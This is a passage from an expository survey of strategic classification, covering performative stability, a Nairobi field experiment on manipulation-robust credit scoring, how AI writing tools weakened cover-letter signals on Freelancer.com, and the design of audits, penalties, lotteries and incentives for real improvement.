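A weight of about 0.45, between these extremes, leads people to generate data from which the lender chooses 0.45 again. Such a model is performatively stable, a term from research on performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the subject in 2020 and analysed when retraining works. A stable model need not be the best one. The error is 0.55 at a weight of 0.45, but 0.51 at 0.37. Retraining treats the current amount of gaming as fixed, so it doesn't account for the gain in honesty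 from lowering the weight further.

Frankel and Kartik show in *Improving Information* that a designer who can commit to a rule should "flatten" it, giving manipulable data less weight than the stable rule does. Commitment matters because the flattened rule always looks like a mistake afterwards. If the lender publishes a weight of 0.37, the weight that best fits the resulting data is 0.54. They give government targeting and Google's search rankings as cases where a designer might be able to commit. In a competitive credit market, each lender makes the best use of the scores it sees, so the market settles on the stable rule, and flattening it would take regulation or collusion.

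The advice to flatten assumes that gaming ability has little to do with merit. If the people a designer wants to accept find it easier to raise a feature than others do, the exaggeration is informative, and the feature may deserve more weight.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated these approaches with three features, in a case they chose because gaming does a lot of harm. Ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on the training data and 4,198 once people responded. With repeated retraining, the error never settled and was still alternating between about 1,100 and 8,400 after a thousand rounds. A rule fitted to the anticipated responses had an error of 7.27 on the training data and 6.86 once people responded.

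Their 2020 version includes a similar simulation in which the designer overestimates the costs by a factor of two and ignores interactions between features. The error was 10.8, compared with 1.9 for a designer who knew the costs and 3,961 for ordinary regression, which ignores gaming. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's theorem shows that a small mistake in the costs can be ruinous in some population, but in this one even a large mistake did far less harm than ignoring gaming.

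### Measuring costs in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues then tested their method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 aspects of how they used their phones, such as calls, texts and battery charging. The app imitated "digital credit" services, which lend to people based on their phone records. In 2018, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Gaming was already a problem for these lenders. A fraudster with 30 SIM cards worked out one firm's approval rules over several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

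Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. To measure costs, they first gave participants a random incentive each week. One message offered 12 Kenyan shillings, or about 12 US cents, for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. Other participants lost money for a behaviour, and some weeks had no incentive. The researchers estimated the costs from how much behaviour changed for each cent of incentive, assuming that the cost of a change rises with the square of its size. The data roughly fitted this assumption, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards.

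By these estimates, sending 20 more texts in a week costs a typical participant the equivalent of about 7 cents. Making 20 more calls costs 96 cents, and receiving 20 more, which requires other people's help, costs $2.22. The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) lists estimates for all the behaviours they tested. The highest are in the billions, probably only because nobody visibly changed those behaviours.

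People also differed in gaming ability. Those who reported advanced technical skills found it 9 per cent easier to change their behaviour. When differences that the survey responses did not account for are included, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

In the second stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings for using their phones like someone with a particular trait, such as a high income or high intelligence. Each offer was based on either a standard model or one that anticipated gaming, and both used at most three features. The standard model was LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. For income, payments under the two models were as follows.

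| Behaviour | Standard model (cents each) | Model that anticipates gaming (cents each) |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing call | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Outgoing text | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming text | +0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

The second model kept most of the weight on calls, which are hard to fake, and cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The next table gives the typical gap in dollars between what people received under the model and what they should have received, averaged over all the traits the app predicted.

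| Situation | Standard model | Model that anticipates gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward, formula shown: forecast | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Reward, formula shown: actual result | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When participants could see the formula, the new model's error was 11 per cent lower than the standard model's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For income alone, the improvement was 5 per cent and could easily have been chance (p = 0.495). Revealing the formula raised the standard model's error by 23 per cent. Switching to the new model at the same time would have limited the rise to 9.3 per cent.

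These results are good evidence that a designer can measure costs well enough to benefit from doing so, but the benefit was modest. The researchers expected the standard model to fail badly, with an error of $7.78, but it did not. Participants who saw the formula changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction in about three-quarters of the estimates, though few of the individual changes were statistically clear. Phone use was also a weak predictor to begin with, explaining less than 3 per cent of the variation in income. A lender with better data and larger sums at stake could have more to lose from gaming, and its applicants would have more reason to try it.

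Much of the gain came from allowing for unexplained differences in gaming ability. When Björkegren and colleagues left these out, their model predicted the rules' performance no better than if they had assumed nobody would change their behaviour. That fits Frankel and Kartik's account, in which gaming hurts accuracy because some people do more of it than others.

Few lenders will run an experiment like this one, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs was only 0.30. In simulations with the income formula revealed, a model built on the guesses had an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard model and $3.59 for one built on measured costs. The guesses made no difference when the formula predicted intelligence instead of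 income.

### When tailored letters became cheap

Even accurate estimates go out of date. Employers used to learn something from a cover letter tailored to the job, because writing one took time and better-suited applicants found it more worthwhile. Text generators removed most of that work in a few months.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where workers submit a price and a short written proposal. They had a language model score each proposal on how closely it engaged with the job description. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a score one standard deviation above average raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Higher-scoring proposals took more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish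 the job.

After text generators spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and the scores no longer predicted whether the people they hired would complete the work. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took more time scored lower. The manipulation cost c(x, y) had fallen to almost nothing for every x, removing the difference in cost between strong and weak applicants.

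Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to the earlier data and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they were hired less when employers had to choose mainly on price. Work histories and other visible characteristics were a poor substitute for informative proposals, since they explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in estimated ability.

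Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website's launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. Only workers on certain membership plans could use it, so the researchers could compare them with the rest. Using the tool raised the tailoring of a letter by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained most. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52 per cent. The drop appeared within the first month and was larger among experienced employers.

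It also affected letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which were which. A worker who still put in the effort therefore got less for it. Employers instead relied more on reputation scores, whose correlation with being contacted rose by 22 per cent. Past jobs are harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers have none.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall number of hires or in wages. The hiring result is largely consistent with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which employers fill almost as many jobs but with different people. The simulation also predicts a 5 per cent fall in average wages, which Cui and colleagues did not see. But they followed the market for only five months after the tool's launch, and some letters remained informative, whereas the simulation assumes that none do. The 19 and 14 per cent figures are best read as the effect of losing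 the signal completely.

Both studies use one website, but *Labor market signals* (2026) reports similar evidence from two field experiments elsewhere. Language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, without winning them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

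Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that letters can become either more or less informative when they take less effort to write. If the most able applicants benefit most from the new tools, letters may distinguish applicants better than before. On Freelancer.com, the weaker writers gained most, and the letters became harder to tell apart.

The designer's own decisions can also change costs. Employers who reward tailored letters create a market for tools that write them, and in this case the website itself supplied one. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's minimax guarantee still holds after any change in costs, as long as the new cost was on the designer's original list. But an employer who had put free letter-writing on that list in 2021 would have had to ignore tailoring from the start, losing a signal that was still worth $26 a bid. Remeasuring costs periodically avoids that loss, although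 on Freelancer.com the measurements would have been out of date within a month.

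## Audits, penalties and random decisions

The possibility of a check can deter a false claim even when the claim takes no effort to make. For example, an employer can call a former employer to confirm that an applicant worked there, although it can't tell from a polished letter how much work went into it. Checks also avoid the main drawback of a fee, which is that honest and dishonest people pay it alike if they submit the same report. When a lender asks for a bank statement, an applicant who invented assets loses the loan and perhaps more, but the request is only a small burden on an honest applicant.

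### The expected cost of a false claim

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add checks to a linear score. The lender accepts applicants whose weighted sum of features reaches a cutoff, and announces, for each feature that people can fake, the probability p of detecting a fake. The letter Δ stands for what a liar stands to lose, which is the difference in utility between getting the loan and getting caught. Suppose an applicant is g points short and fakes a feature that has weight w and costs c per unit to fake. The expected cost of doing so is

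g·c/w + p·Δ.

The first term is the usual manipulation cost, since the applicant needs g/w false units. The second is the loss that the checks impose on an applicant who makes a false claim. An applicant whose claim is true incurs neither.

In the paper's example, the applicant is one point short and every feature has weight 1. A loan is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2. The table shows the cost of each way to gain the missing point.

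| Way to gain the point | No checks | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Inflate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Earn more income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An applicant who overstates assets when the detection rate p is 0.05 will earn the credential instead when p is 0.4. The switch comes at p = 0.2, where the expected cost of overstating assets, 0.2 + 2p, equals the credential's cost of 0.6. For income, the threshold is 0.15. The lender must meet both thresholds, because an applicant who faces a detection rate of 0.2 on assets but only 0.05 on income will inflate income at an expected cost of 0.4. A loan office and an admissions office could therefore see quite different behaviour from people with identical costs, just because they check claims at different rates.

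An applicant who has no honest way to gain the point must either lie or go without the loan. Faking assets is then worthwhile until 0.2 + 2p reaches 1, so the lender needs a detection rate of 0.4 to deter it. The checks exclude the applicant instead of encouraging improvement.

The weight the score gives to assets affects how much checking the lender needs. If that weight doubles and the applicant is still one point short, the applicant needs only half as many false units. The manipulation cost falls to 0.1, so the detection rate has to rise to 0.25.

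Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the chance of detection depends on which features people fake, not on the size of the lie. With linear costs, a liar then does best to fake a single feature, since faking a second only adds another chance of getting caught. If large lies are easier to detect, splitting the lie across two features can be better. Suppose a lender detects 40 per cent of full-sized fakes but only 10 per cent of half-sized ones. If detection is independent across features, two half-sized fakes both escape detection 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single full-sized fake.

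### Whom to inspect

A designer with a limited number of checks has to decide whose claims to inspect. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) considers agencies that combine their records with what people report about themselves. A homelessness service, for example, may have a household's benefit records but depend on its members' accounts of their drug use. Without audits, people in this model lose nothing by misreporting, so a deterministic score can keep them truthful only if it ignores everything they report.

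Suppose acceptance is worth 1, and a liar who fails an audit loses the acceptance and pays a fine of c. If the agency audits accepted reports with probability q, a lie that wins acceptance gains 1 − (1 + c)q on average. Honesty is best when q is at least 1/(1 + c). This threshold is 1/2 for a fine of 1 and 1/4 for a fine of 3.

Estornell and colleagues proved that the best policy is to skip any accepted report that must be true given the agency's records, and to audit all the others with equal probability. If the agency accepts 200 reports, has records that rule out a decisive lie in 80 of them and can carry out 30 audits, it audits each of the other 120 with probability 0.25. Equal probabilities are best because every successful lie earns the same reward, so liars would make whichever claim the agency was least likely to audit.

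The policy can still be hard to compute. Deciding which reports must be true is NP-hard when the features are related in complicated ways. Calculating the remaining incentive to lie is harder still, though simulation gives a good estimate. When the number of places is fixed, removing one liar gives the place to somebody else, and finding the best policy is NP-hard even with four applicants. But auditing every winner with equal probability leaves no incentive to lie if (1 + c) times the number of audits is at least the number of places, where c is the fine. For 100 places, 20 audits and a fine of 4 are enough.

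Equal audit rates make sense for yes-or-no decisions, but when a bigger claim earns a bigger reward, it needs more checking. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, take the case of students who mark their own home exams, with scores between 0 and 1, and a teacher who can make some of them resit in class. The grade cannot go below −ξ even for cheats, and the teacher must never give honest students less than they deserve. The teacher picks a floor γ and gives that grade, without checking, to anyone who reports γ or less. A student who reports a higher score t has to resit with probability

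(t − γ)/(t + ξ).

A cheat who claims t gets t if the teacher does not check and −ξ otherwise, so the expected grade is γ whatever the claim. Honest students get at least γ, so nobody gains by cheating. If the floor γ is 0.5 and the lowest possible grade −ξ is 0, a student who claims 0.8 resits with probability 0.375 and one who claims 1 with probability 0.5. If true scores range evenly from 0 to 1, the teacher checks about 15 per cent of the class. However, the weaker half of the class all get 0.5, which raises the average grade by 0.125. Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule meeting their conditions can both check fewer students and inflate grades less.

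### What the other applicants do

Estornell and colleagues ask whether one person gains by lying when everyone else is honest. When many people lie at once, a fixed number of audits can cover a smaller share of reports. In the example with 30 audits, if another 80 people submit false reports that the agency's records cannot confirm or refute, the audit rate falls from 25 to 15 per cent. With a fine of 3, each lie then gains 0.4.

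Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, plan for the worst equilibrium, in which indifferent agents do whatever hurts the designer most. In their example, the designer pays 1 to agents who report a low type and 2 to those who report a high type, and fines agents 4 for falsely reporting a high type. If the audit rate is exactly a quarter, a low type gains nothing by lying but might lie anyway, so the designer has to audit slightly more often. No rate is best, because any rate above a quarter could be slightly lower and still deter lying. Their algorithm gets as close to the optimum as the designer likes, in time that grows with the square of the number of types.

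In *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023) likewise plan for the equilibrium with the most liars, but they let applicants improve their true features as well as lie. They found that auditing all accepted reports with equal probability is best whether the lender wants to maximize profit or the number of people who improve. Suppose 1,000 applicants submit acceptable reports, the lender can audit 100 of them, acceptance is worth 1 and the fine is 4. A liar then loses 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5 on average, so people who can improve for less than 0.5 do so.

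The lender might do better still by spending part of the audit budget on reducing the cost of improvement, for instance through lessons in managing money. If spending b out of a budget B multiplies everyone's cost of improvement by s(b), and everyone values acceptance equally, the best split maximises (B − b)/s(b). With a budget of 9 and s(b) = 1/(1 + b), the lender should spend 4 on these subsidies, which cuts the cost of improvement to a fifth, and 5 on audits. The highest original cost at which people still choose to improve is then almost three times what it would be if the lender spent the whole budget on audits. This result depends heavily on s, which nobody has measured for a real lender.

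Applicants pay the most in fines when the lender audits at a moderate rate, because the lender finds few of the many lies when audits are rare, and few people lie when audits are frequent. Estornell, Chen and colleagues saw this pattern in simulations based on four data sets about incomes, law students and credit.

### Checks on several features

An applicant's rent on a feature is what they save by faking it instead of taking their best honest option. In the three-feature example, the rent is 0.4 on assets and 0.3 on income. Checks deter faking when p·Δ is at least as large as the rent.

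Suppose a lender has many applicants with different rents, and Δ is 2 for everyone. One hundred people would overstate their assets, with rents spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, and 60 would inflate their income, with rents spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. Raising a detection rate by one percentage point raises p·Δ by 0.02, which deters five more people on assets but only 1.5 on income. If checks cost the same and every deterred lie is worth the same, the lender should raise the rate on assets to 20 per cent, where it deters everyone, before it starts checking income, even though the largest rents are on income. When large rents are rarer than small ones, the lender divides its money so that the last unit spent on each feature brings the same benefit. This rule, which Ebrahimi and Franceschetti derive in general form, assumes that people who can no longer profit from faking one feature do not switch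 to another.

Applicants also differ in how much they lose if caught. With a rent of 0.4, an applicant who would lose 2 stops gaming once the detection rate reaches 20 per cent, but one who would lose only 1 doesn't stop until it reaches 40 per cent. Deterring the second applicant may cost the lender more than it is worth, so the best audit policy can leave some gaming in place.

The problem becomes much harder when people can choose between several features to fake. Suppose each fake stops paying at a detection rate of one half, and the rates can add up to at most 1.5, so the lender can close off three features out of five. There are five kinds of applicant:

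| Applicant | Features they can fake |
|---|---|
| 1 | A or B |
| 2 | A or C |
| 3 | B or C |
| 4 | A or D |
| 5 | D or E |

Closing off only one of an applicant's two routes doesn't deter the applicant, who can use the other. Auditing A, B and C deters applicants 1, 2 and 3, while auditing A, B and D deters only 1 and 4. If each feature is a point in a network and each applicant is a link between two points, the lender is looking for the three points with the most links among them. With five features it can try every combination, but the general problem, known as densest k-subgraph, is NP-hard. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti used it to prove that allocating audits is NP-hard too.

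The problem is hard because of the cap and the overlap together. If the lender can buy as many checks as it likes at a fixed price, the problem has a fast solution, and for networks like this one it becomes a minimum cut problem. Closing off B is worth more once A is closed off, and without a cap the lender can always close off both when the pair is worth the price. The fast solution applies when the lender values only deterrence. If the lender also values catching people who still lie, the problem's complexity is an open question.

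A lender who does not know the rents can try different detection rates and observe the results. For one feature, the total loss over T applicants, compared with using the best fixed rate, grows like √T if the rents follow a smooth, decreasing distribution. It can grow like T^(2/3) if the rents bunch at particular values, because the lender then has to locate each bunch. For a million applicants, the two losses would be 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

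### Checks that accuse honest people

In most of these models, audits never make mistakes. Das and colleagues use that assumption to prove that harsher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the designer and society. Estornell, Chen and colleagues find that a larger audit budget never makes the lender worse off. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a different conclusion when they allow audits to flag honest applicants by mistake.

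Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, and the other half can get a loan only by faking their data, which costs 0.2. If a loan is worth 1 and Δ is 2, faking stops being worthwhile once the detection rate reaches 40 per cent. The checks also wrongly flag honest applicants at a tenth of the rate at which they catch liars.

| Detection rate | Qualified applicants refused | Unqualified applicants accepted | Correct decisions |
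|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 2% | 80% | 59% |
| 39% | 3.9% | 61% | 68% |
| 40% | 4% | 0% | 98% |
| 80% | 8% | 0% | 96% |

Accuracy is highest at the lowest rate that deters lying. Above that rate, extra checks only produce more false accusations, because there are no liars left to deter. The harm to accused people is a further reason not to exceed it. If the penalty is very severe, honest people may stop applying. When Δ is 20, an honest applicant can expect no gain from applying once the detection rate reaches 50 per cent.

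The jump at 40 per cent is sharp because all unqualified applicants have the same rent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also simulated 12,000 varied applicants. In that simulation, the lender's objective peaked at a detection rate of about 80 per cent, and overall welfare peaked at about 75 per cent.

Errors are also a problem for the self-marked exam. A student whose true average is 0.8 may score 0.7 on the resit, so a teacher who treats every mismatch as cheating would punish honest students. For this case, Meir and colleagues build truthful mechanisms from scoring rules, which are formulas that give an honest estimate the highest expected score. They do not show that these mechanisms are the best available.

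### Rare harsh penalties and frequent mild ones

Because people respond only to p·Δ, a lender can halve its checks and still deter lying just as well if it doubles what liars lose. Checks cost money and wrongly turn away good customers, so a lender that is not harmed by false accusations will choose the harshest penalty the law allows and check as little as possible. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti compare this with Gary Becker's 1968 economic analysis of crime.

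A social planner would also count what happens to the people falsely accused. If the harm to each of them grows with the square of Δ, the planner's best choice is

Δ = √(2(qα + k)/(hqα)),

where q is the share of qualified applicants, α is the rate of false flags relative to true ones, k is the cost of checking and h is the weight on the harm. Take q = 0.5, α = 0.1, k = 0.1 and h = 0.375, with a rent of 0.8 as in the table. The planner chooses a Δ of 4 and a detection rate of 20 per cent. A lender with a legal maximum of 8 chooses 8 and 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 honest applicants, the planner's policy wrongly flags 20 and the lender's flags 10, but each of the lender's 10 suffers four times as much, so the total harm is twice as great.

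The rent does not appear in the formula, so if lying becomes more tempting, the planner should check more often and leave the penalty unchanged. All of this depends on harm growing faster than the penalty. If doubling the penalty only doubled the harm, every mix would cause the same total harm, and the planner would choose the one the lender prefers. Squared harm is an assumption, though it seems reasonable when a penalty could make someone lose their home.

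### Lotteries and noise

Audits use chance to decide whose claims to check, but honest applicants get the same decision whether or not they are checked, barring errors. A designer who cannot check anything can use chance in the decision itself. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of all applicants have feature 1 and are unqualified, and the other half have feature 2 and are qualified. Changing from 1 to 2 costs 0.5, and acceptance is worth 1. If the designer accepts only 2, everyone shows 2, and the classifier is right half the time. If the designer always accepts 2 and accepts 1 with probability one half, altering the data gains 0.5 and costs 0.5, so applicants have no reason to do it, and accuracy rises to 75 per cent.

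*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) confirms that the best randomised classifier is never less accurate than the best deterministic one, and that their errors fall at the same rate as the training sample grows. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people spend on altering their data. They prove, as their main theorem, that some truthful rule is always the most efficient when there is a single feature, people can lower it without effort, and the effort of changing it satisfies the triangle inequality.

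The example of the lender whose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 shows why. The published cutoff of 7 makes no errors, but applicants spend an average of 0.1 each on reaching it, measured in units where a loan is worth 1, so its efficiency is 0.90. The gradual lottery between scores of 4 and 6 is wrong 5 per cent of the time but wastes no effort, so its efficiency is 0.95. The theorem can fail if a unit of effort counts for less than a unit of accuracy, and a lender who ignores applicants' effort would prefer the cutoff.

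Braverman and Garg also give an example in which a lottery separates two types that can imitate each other for free, which no deterministic classifier can do. But the separation depends on how both types break ties. The unqualified type is indifferent between keeping its feature and paying for a better one. The qualified type gains by paying for the better feature, but would gain just as much by imitating the unqualified type for free.

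Lotteries have practical problems that audits mostly avoid. Once everyone reports honestly because of the lottery, the designer is tempted to abandon it, since accepting only the applicants with feature 2 would be right every time. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomised classifier that beats the best deterministic one creates this kind of temptation, so it works only if the designer can commit to using it. Applicants must also report before they know the result of the draw. In the learning method of Hutton and colleagues, the designer reveals the rule first, so the randomness deters nobody. If three lenders each accept half of the unqualified applicants, an unqualified person who applies to all three has an 87.5 per cent chance of a loan, so the lenders would need to coordinate. The law may also require identical decisions for identical applicants.

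Noise in the data can have the same effect as a lottery. Suppose noise outside the designer's control makes people with a true feature of 1 appear as 2 half the time. A deterministic rule that accepts everyone who appears as 2 then has the same 75 per cent accuracy. Braverman and Garg suggest that a regulator could more easily limit what a designer sees than make the designer honour a lottery. Noise can also help when two equally qualified groups have different manipulation costs. In their model, a single cutoff chosen for overall accuracy is less accurate for the smaller group, whether its costs are higher or lower. With enough noise, nobody alters their data, and the classifier is equally accurate for both groups and in some cases more accurate overall.

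A working check still gives the lender far more information than a lottery does. In the false-accusation example, faking costs 0.2 and qualified people already send the highest possible report, so the lender cannot raise its cutoff. A lottery that deters faking can give qualified applicants at most a 20-percentage-point better chance than unqualified ones, so its accuracy is at most 60 per cent. Checking was 98 per cent accurate, and would be 100 per cent accurate if it never flagged honest people. If reports had no upper limit, the lender could raise the cutoff out of the liars' reach and would need neither checks nor a lottery.

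### Evidence from real institutions

Proofs and simulations support these audit policies. The simulations by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti and by Estornell, Chen and colleagues used assumed costs to compute how applicants would respond. Neither team tested an audit rate on real applicants, whereas Björkegren and colleagues tested their scoring rule on people in Nairobi.

Some real programs have the partial verification and penalties that these models assume. Das and colleagues describe Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit open only to people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can verify only some of the claims. They also cite penalties for toll evasion in Virginia and unlicensed exporting in China. Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the toll itself plus a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll with the full fee, evasion no longer saves money in their model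 once the state catches about one driver in twenty. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. If the whole turnover were profit, catching between one in five and one in ten exporters would be enough to make the offense unprofitable. These rates are calculated from the size of the penalties and do not show how drivers or exporters behave.

There is better evidence on who gets audited. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, the US tax agency has historically audited a disproportionate number of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. The audits fell especially on Black filers, who are more likely than white filers to claim the credit. Daniel Werfel, as head of the agency, acknowledged the problem to Congress and announced that the agency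 would shift its enforcement towards people with high incomes. The disparity doesn't show how many false claims the old audits deterred.

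## Real improvement and the burden on honest applicants

Checks on asset figures can lead an applicant to earn a credential instead of inventing savings. Most of the models so far don't account for this kind of real improvement. They assume that the correct label depends only on the features an applicant starts with, so they treat anything the applicant does afterwards as a nuisance. That is reasonable for forging a payslip, but not for finding a better job, which can change the correct label.

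### One income figure, two kinds of change

Suppose three loan applicants each raise the monthly income on their form from 3,000 to 3,500. The first edits a payslip. The second moves to a permanent job that pays more and can now keep up the repayments. The third works overtime for the two months the lender checks and then stops. The third applicant reports a true figure but is no more likely to repay than before, so a true report is not enough to show real improvement.

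Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, draw the line by cause and effect. A response is improvement if it changes the outcome the classifier is trying to predict, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. For a whole population, they define the improvement that a classifier f brings about as

I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before.

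I(f) is an average, so it can be positive even when a rule leads more applicants to forge documents than to improve. If a rule leads 10 per cent of applicants to become able to repay and another 30 per cent to forge documents, I(f) is 0.1, and the rule counts as encouraging improvement.

The distinction can reverse the advice on where to set a cut-off. In the lender example, applicants have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 10, are creditworthy from 5 upwards, and will raise their scores by as much as 2 points at a cost of 1 per point.

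| Published cut | Errors if added points are false | Errors if added points are real | Creditworthy applicants if added points are real | Average cost to those creditworthy from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| 6 | 10% | 0% | 60% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.4 |

If the added points reflect real improvement, a cut of 5 leads everyone between 3 and 5 to become creditworthy. The raised cut of 7, which was right when applicants were gaming, prevents this improvement. Someone on 4 would need three points and doesn't try, and the people who do make an effort were already creditworthy.

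### Which kinds of effort a score can reward

The lender wants to reward applicants who get a better job, not those who edit a payslip, but it sees only the income figure. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when an evaluator who observes only the results can still use a score to steer people towards one kind of effort.

In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Feature i rises with the weighted sum Σ α_ji·x_j, possibly with diminishing returns, where x_j is the effort spent on action j and α_ji measures how much that action helps feature i. The evaluator publishes a score based on the features, and the agent divides its effort to maximize that score.

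Their main example is a student with a test mark and a homework mark. In a version without diminishing returns, an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark alone, and an hour of looking up answers adds 3 to the homework mark alone. The table shows what each hour adds to the final grade.

| Weight on test and homework | Study | Cheat on the test | Look up homework answers |
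|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% and 80% | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Studying raises both marks, though it is never the quickest way to raise either one. If the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade, a student who cares only about the grade will spend every hour studying.

This stops working if dishonesty raises marks too quickly. Suppose an hour of cheating or of looking up answers adds 5 points instead of 3. The student can then replace an hour of study with 0.4 hours of each, get the same two marks, and have 0.2 hours left over to raise them further. No choice of weights can prevent this, nor can any more elaborate rule that rewards higher marks.

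Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such substitution is the only obstacle. If no other mix of actions produces the same features with less effort, suitable weights exist, and a linear program finds them quickly. A weighted sum can therefore induce a given pattern of effort whenever some monotone rule, one under which higher features never hurt, can do so. Whether the weights exist depends on which actions the evaluator wants to see, not on how much of each. Choosing the best of many possible patterns of effort is NP-hard in general.

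In the earlier example, an applicant could raise the income figure by one point by inflating it, at a cost of 0.3, or by earning more, at a cost of 0.8. Both actions raise the same feature, so the theorem implies that no score can make earning more the better choice. For that, earning more would also have to improve another feature, such as a tax record that is hard to forge.

The credential is more promising because it is a separate feature. With equal weights, a point costs 0.2 through overstated assets, 0.3 through inflated income and 0.6 through the credential. If the lender gives the credential more than three times the weight of assets and more than twice the weight of income, the credential becomes the least costly way to gain a point. The lender loses accuracy if those weights differ from the ones that best predict repayment.

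Kleinberg and Raghavan's result requires that some further increase in the features always raises the score, which limits how far it applies to classifiers. A cut-off does not meet this condition, because an applicant who has cleared it gains nothing by going further. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) covers this case by modelling agents who do enough to pass with reasonably high probability. It also allows for agents who don't fully understand the classifier or how one feature affects another.

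### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the evaluator knows which actions are worthwhile and how each one changes the features. Miller and colleagues show that a designer needs this kind of knowledge.

They describe a software company whose records show that better engineers contribute more to open-source projects. Perhaps contributing makes people better engineers, or good engineers enjoy contributing. The records could look the same either way. If the company starts rewarding contributions, applicants will make more of them, but their skill will rise only if the first explanation is right.

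To turn this into a theorem, suppose someone has a method that always finds a rule that encourages improvement, or reports failure if there is none. Its only inputs are data on the variables and the costs of changing them. Such a method could be used to discover causes:

1. Take two variables with a direct causal link of unknown direction, such as contributions and skill.
2. Ask the method for a rule that raises skill, and set the costs so that people can afford to change only their contributions.
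3. If contributions affect skill, some rule works, and the method must return one.
4. If skill affects contributions, no change in contributions can raise skill, and the method must report failure.

Running the method once for each link in the network would reveal all the links' directions. Observational data alone cannot determine those directions in general, so the method must use causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that when one variable affects another, some change in the first raises the second on average. Miller and colleagues show that this assumption holds for a broad family of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

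Features that don't cause the outcome can still be useful to a designer. A coding test measures skill without creating it, but if learning to program is easier than cheating on the test, a rule based on the test alone will make people better programmers. Features that seem to cause the outcome may also turn out not to. Miller and colleagues, for example, cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity.

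The theorem rules out a method that can design good incentives from old records in every case. A designer may still find a good rule by luck, and the theorem doesn't limit what designers can learn from experiments.

### Paying for the change instead of the report

Once a designer knows that an action improves the outcome, a payment can be useful again. Fees attached to reports failed because everyone who sends the same report pays the same fee. A subsidy for the credential, paid to the college that teaches the course, reaches only those who take it. The subsidy doesn't depend on what applicants claim about themselves or need to sort them by how much they want the loan.

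In the running example, the credential costs an applicant 0.6, and overstating assets costs 0.2 plus 2p, where p is the probability of detection. With a subsidy of s, the applicant prefers the credential when

s > 0.4 − 2p.

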